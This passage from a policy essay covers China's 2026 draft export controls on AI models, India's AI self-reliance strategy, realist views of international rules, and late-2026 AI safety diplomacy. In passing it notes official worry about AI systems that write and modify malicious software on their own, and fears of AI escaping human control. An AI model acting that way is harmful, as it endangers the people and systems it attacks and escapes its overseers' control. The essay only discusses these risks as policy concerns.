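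According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex, a model would need an export licence if training it took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as its core data. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or foreign access through an API, website or app. New open releases would not be exempt, but they could qualify for automatic licences.

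The August paper had described four forms that a gradual restriction might take, and the draft matches some of them closely.

| Form forecast in August 2026 | What the October draft contains |
|---|---|
| Publish weights about six months after selling access | No compulsory delay |
| Require licences above a size or capability threshold | Licences for the largest and highest-ranked models |
| Sell some abilities through an API but leave them out of the published weights | No rule on separate abilities, but API access stays free while weight transfers come under control |
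| Give better access to friendly countries | No country tiers |

Kotasthane and colleagues predicted the form well. The draft is some evidence against their date and stronger evidence against their mechanism. By their account, foreign customers were not yet locked in and labs elsewhere were not yet doing China's work for it, so Beijing should have had little reason to act.

The best defence of the forecast is that Beijing has not yet withheld much. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, relays a state-affiliated account's statement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration became compulsory. If the ministry keeps granting licences automatically, real restriction could still begin in 2028.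 But a licensing system lets the ministry refuse later without a new law.

Security concerns may explain the timing of the controls better than market thresholds do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Powerful American models had already made Beijing worry about cyberattacks. Kotasthane and colleagues included security pressure in their model, but they expected it to build as Chinese models came to dominate the world market. A simpler realism, in which a government controls a dangerous technology as soon as it recognises the danger, would have predicted the timing better in this case.

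The draft also bears on their comparison with solar power. They argued that China never restricted exports of solar panels because it profited from selling them everywhere, and that the same logic protects open models. The ministries propose to control several technologies for making solar equipment, but not the finished products. They treat AI in much the same way, allowing foreigners to use the service while controlling the transfer of the technology behind it. On that view, a model's weights are closer to a factory's methods than to a panel, and the solar precedent offers them less protection than the paper assumed.

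### What India should do

Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to keep access to several model ecosystems and avoid depending on either China or the United States. They choose four segments for atmashakti, or self-strength: applications, data, fine-tuning for particular fields, and the design of hardware for edge inference, which means running models on devices such as phones and machines instead of in data centres. Hardware design suits India because it has so many chip designers.

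Using several ecosystems makes sense for the country but may not appeal to each company. Indian firms are switching to Chinese models because the models are cheap, and one investor told Nikkei Asia that start-ups were cutting costs by "an order of magnitude". A start-up that keeps its software compatible with a second supplier bears the expense itself, while much of the benefit goes to the country. The paper has no proposal for who should pay. Government purchasing rules could help, and such a policy would be consistent with Pai's 2025 column.

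Supporters of sovereign foundation models, meaning general models a country trains for itself, think this advice concedes too much. The Indian government sided with them in April 2025 when it chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, to build one. A country that only fine-tunes, or adjusts, models made by others may never learn to make its own. Commercial developers may also neglect languages that bring in little money. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

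The paper doesn't address this case directly, and it leaves foundation models off its list of segments without explaining why. Pai's 2021 argument against technological sovereignty, that no country can replicate what the whole world invents, offers part of an answer. Cost is another part. The Indian government could afford $200 million once, but it would have to spend again every few months to stay near the frontier, and final training runs account for only a minority of what labs spend on computing for research and development. These are good reasons not to try to match the best American and Chinese models. They are weaker reasons not to build a smaller model that serves Indian languages and keeps Indian engineers in practice.

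Critics also warn that free models create dependence, because companies build products around them and later find it expensive to switch. Kotasthane and colleagues largely agree. They note that AI software needs continuing updates and support, whereas a solar panel keeps working after its supplier has gone. They suggest using several suppliers, and they expect labs elsewhere to take over if China stops releasing free models. Kotasthane wrote that "the genie is out of the bottle" in *When Will China Block Its Open-weight Models?* (2026), his newsletter version of the paper.

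That is probably true of the method, since any rich company can now publish weights. It is less certain that enough companies will keep choosing to, and Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. Kotasthane and colleagues count "emerging European and Indian players" among the labs that would keep open models coming without China, but their advice for India does not include building such models.

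## Global rules and AI safety in a realist view

Beijing can enforce its draft export order on Chinese developers, but no government can enforce a rule on every country that builds AI, so each country would need its own reason to obey. Realists doubt that such reasons last. Pai shares this doubt but still sees some value in rules.

### The cost of broken norms

Pai (2024), in *The West’s disregard for global norms is endangering the world*, returned to the Athenians at Melos, whom he had quoted to Varma two years earlier. This time he added that, after the famous line, the Athenians besieged the island, killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 settlers to take it over. He thought the United States, China and Russia were all wrecking the rules-based order, but he was hardest on the West because China and Russia had never claimed to promote one.

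One of his examples was the World Trade Organization, which he said the United States had "asphyxiated". The United States had blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear a case. After that, a government that lost a dispute could keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear. Pai exaggerated when he called the organisation dead, since most world trade in 2024 still followed its terms, but a strong state had disabled an important rule without leaving the treaty.

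Pai expected realists to reply that Western governments had only ever supported international law because it served them. He did not dispute this, but answered that until about a decade earlier, people had increasingly believed that laws and institutions could settle difficult disputes. That belief matters because governments act on it. Developing countries were making expensive climate investments in the hope that the West would keep its commitments, and they had less reason for that hope when the West broke its word on trade. Pai's argument gives norms a larger role than strict realism does, since a strict realist would expect each agreement to depend on the interests behind it. His fear was reasonable, because Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement in his first term, and he ordered a second withdrawal ten months after the column appeared.

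The column fits less well with Pai's own idea of the national interest. He was responding to the economist Angus Deaton, who had written that people have a duty to help anyone in distress but "additional obligations" to their fellow citizens. Pai took this to mean that rich countries may ethically put their own citizens before the world's poor, and he objected. But he defines India's national interest as the well-being of Indians, which gives them much the same priority. His better point is that a government cannot consistently claim a right to be selfish over trade and then ask others to be selfless over the environment. That argument relies only on reciprocity, which a realist can defend.

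Pai can also be surprisingly hopeful about agreements. In a December 2023 column excerpted on the Takshashila Institution's commentary page, he called progress on climate change "unprecedented". Scientists and then governments had agreed on the problem, and governments had set targets and timelines, while the world lacked a stable order. His 2022 theory of order would not predict this. Pai himself called international agreement on climate "the easy part", and one explanation is that countries commit to little by signing the Paris Agreement, which lets each choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

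In 2024 Pai urged the world to take up a Chinese proposal for a treaty in which nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Nobody can verify such a promise, because it concerns intentions. But India already had a no-first-use policy, so other countries that signed would have been accepting a limit India had already set for itself.

### Capability before rules

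If strong states can break rules when they like, a weaker state might decide to become stronger before it relies on rules. Strong states also decide most of what goes into the rules, so a state with little capability will live under rules that others wrote for their own benefit. On this argument, a weaker state should build AI capability before it depends on AI rules.

Pai told Varma that the rules depend on who the hegemon is, and his columns treat technology as a source of power. In *A New World Order*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, Menon (2025) similarly defines international order as rules, norms and institutions "established by the great powers". Applying Pai's premises to AI rules is an inference from his work, and so is the advice to put capability first.

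The Indian government talks about rules differently from Pai. *India's Policy for a Rules-Based Order*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI), cites a speech in which Narendra Modi said that rules should rest on "the consent of all, not on the power of the few". Pai's account is closer to how rules have usually come about, but Modi's position is sensible for a country that is not yet one of the powerful few.

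BasisPoint Insight's *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?* applies the capability argument to AI. It proposes talks based on the American and Soviet nuclear arms negotiations, and warns that Washington and Beijing, left to themselves, might see the need only after AI had escaped human control. It argues that other countries should therefore intervene, that they need capable models of their own to do so, and that India should build several. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy did not go as far as advising India to build such models. If only countries with leading models write the rules, atmashakti will not give India a say, and India would have to use its chip designers and large market as bargaining power instead.

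The idea that a country should build its strength before it helps write the rules is also doubtful. Building AI capability takes years, and meanwhile other governments and companies will settle standards and design products around them. A country that waits until it is strong may find the important choices already made. The argument is a good reason not to depend on rules for protection, but a country can accept it and still take part in writing them.

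### Who steers the technology

In October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which argued for developing technology as fast as possible and listed "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas holding it back. Pai replied in Mint with *The techno-optimist’s agenda must heed the consequences too*, which he summed up on his blog as "We believe that the steering wheel is more important than the accelerator." He wrote that he also believed in technology, free markets and human ingenuity, but that the manifesto "undermines the very cause it seeks to promote".

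Pai places much of the responsibility for steering technology on the people who design and sell it. In *Technology and Policy*, an undated essay for people in the technology industry, he recalled that computer executives had sold the Nazi regime equipment that helped it commit genocide. He accepted that a tool's effects depend on its user, but argued that designers can make abuse less likely and that "many consequences can be anticipated, if you try". Founding Fuel's *AI as a global public good* (2019) quotes his view that science will give us AI and gene editing, while philosophy will help us think about "how and how not to put them to use". The Takshashila Institution's *Nitin Pai speaks at a panel on 'a Values Based Approach'* reports that in March 2020 he said technologists should learn from the humanities and social sciences to foresee the political effects of their systems. He was especially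 concerned that China's growing role in technology might weaken freedom and pluralism without anyone noticing.

This approach works best where companies are free to choose and governments can punish bad choices. In the same essay, however, Pai observed that private technology companies increasingly look like instruments of national power. He criticised Chinese firms for supplying their government with surveillance technology for use in Xinjiang and Tibet. The engineers at those firms may have foreseen how it would be used but had little say. A country that steers technology carefully is also exposed to what less careful countries build.

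Pai does not appear to have published any statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on loss of human control over it.

Others at the Takshashila Institution discussed a strategy paper on superintelligence in the podcast *When AI Gets Too Smart*. They asked whether states should consider sabotaging a rival's AI project if it threatened global stability, and how people could keep ultimate oversight. Deterrence by sabotage is a realist's substitute for a treaty. Each state holds back because it expects rivals to disable any project that comes too close to giving it dominance. This doesn't need a common authority to enforce it, but each side must be able to see what the other is building.

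The Takshashila Institution sets out other priorities on its research page, *Artificial Intelligence*. It undertakes to build capabilities and mitigate short-term risks, and in the long term it aims to strengthen the domestic research and innovation ecosystem. It also follows regulation, and in February 2026 Arindam Goswami, Bharath Reddy and three colleagues published *State of AI Governance, 2025*.

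### The diplomacy of November 2026

On 25 September 2026 Reddy argued in The Indian Express that the United States and China were unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI, even though an agreement to limit AI looked more plausible than it had for years. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments on slowing down, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Fear of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

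A realist would expect this because Beijing pulls ahead if only Washington slows down, while neither loses ground if both carry on. Each government therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a slower race.

Events in November fit Reddy's forecast. After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. None of this limits what either country's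 companies may build. However, two months without a limit is weak evidence for the forecast, because arms agreements usually take years.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign.

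The Paris Call fits poorly with the idea that capability gives a country influence over rules. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers, yet it could not get the two countries that matter most to sign. Perhaps only the most capable countries gain such influence, but then the argument offers little to India. The signatories also fit poorly with a theory centred on states, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises that their own government did not. American companies evidently still have some policy of their own, although a promise to test "where appropriate" probably did not constrain them much.

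On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complained that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. A UN framework would give other countries a say, which is one reason to expect the two leading powers to resist it. Pai wrote in 2024 that the UN had become "a bit player". That judgment will need revising if Washington and Beijing accept independent oversight by November 2027, while a declaration without inspectors would support it.

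Realism that considers only relative advantage has more trouble explaining why the American and Chinese governments keep talking. Pai noted in 2023 that Joe Biden and Xi had reached "some agreement" on working together to manage AI risks, after six months of preparation by senior officials and four hours of talks. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both American presidents evidently expected to gain something from the talks.

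### Harms that cross borders

They stand to gain protection from harms that would cross borders. Someone could use a model to find flaws in common banking software and attack banks in Mumbai, wherever the model was developed. A pathogen designed with a model's help could spread just as widely. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in working with China to make AI safer, even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow its own development.

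This is a serious problem for putting capability first. India could build excellent models and still suffer an attack or accident that began with a foreign model. Good models would help India defend itself, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers did, but they would not make foreign developers more careful. A common limit on such harms would serve India's interest directly.

The problem is greater for Pai than for a textbook realist. A government that cares only about relative power can tolerate a disaster that hurts its rival just as badly. Pai puts the people's well-being first, so other countries' losses do not offset their own.

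A realist can accept all this and still doubt that an agreement would last. A shared interest in avoiding harm does not settle who should make sacrifices, and each government would like the others to be careful while its own companies press ahead. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) describes safer AI as technically feasible but finds America and China at odds, and American labs at odds with their own authorities. Governments also move slowly. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) warns that most institutions cannot keep up with AI's capabilities, so negotiators could easily sign an agreement that is already out of date.

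A simple calculation shows why verification matters. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of advantage by secretly breaking a limit, and would lose 30 if others found out and abandoned the limit too. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is greater than one in three. If the gain rises to 20, as it might when a lead in AI seems decisive, the chance must be greater than two in three to deter cheating. The danger of a shared disaster helps hold an agreement together by making its collapse more harmful, but a close race makes cheating more tempting.

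Arms control has sometimes met this standard. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and each could check on the other by satellite. The treaty lasted thirty years. It ended, as a realist would have predicted, when the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited.

Governments could check some AI limits in a similar way. The largest training runs need big data centres full of advanced chips, and satellites and sales records can help reveal both. Inspectors would still need some access inside to learn what the chips are computing. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can count the copies, so an agreement on very large training runs has a better chance of lasting than one on the spread of models. Sharing warnings about serious incidents should be easier still,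 because a government that gives warnings can expect warnings in return. Strong states would benefit from such rules too, so India could press for them before it has models that rival America's.
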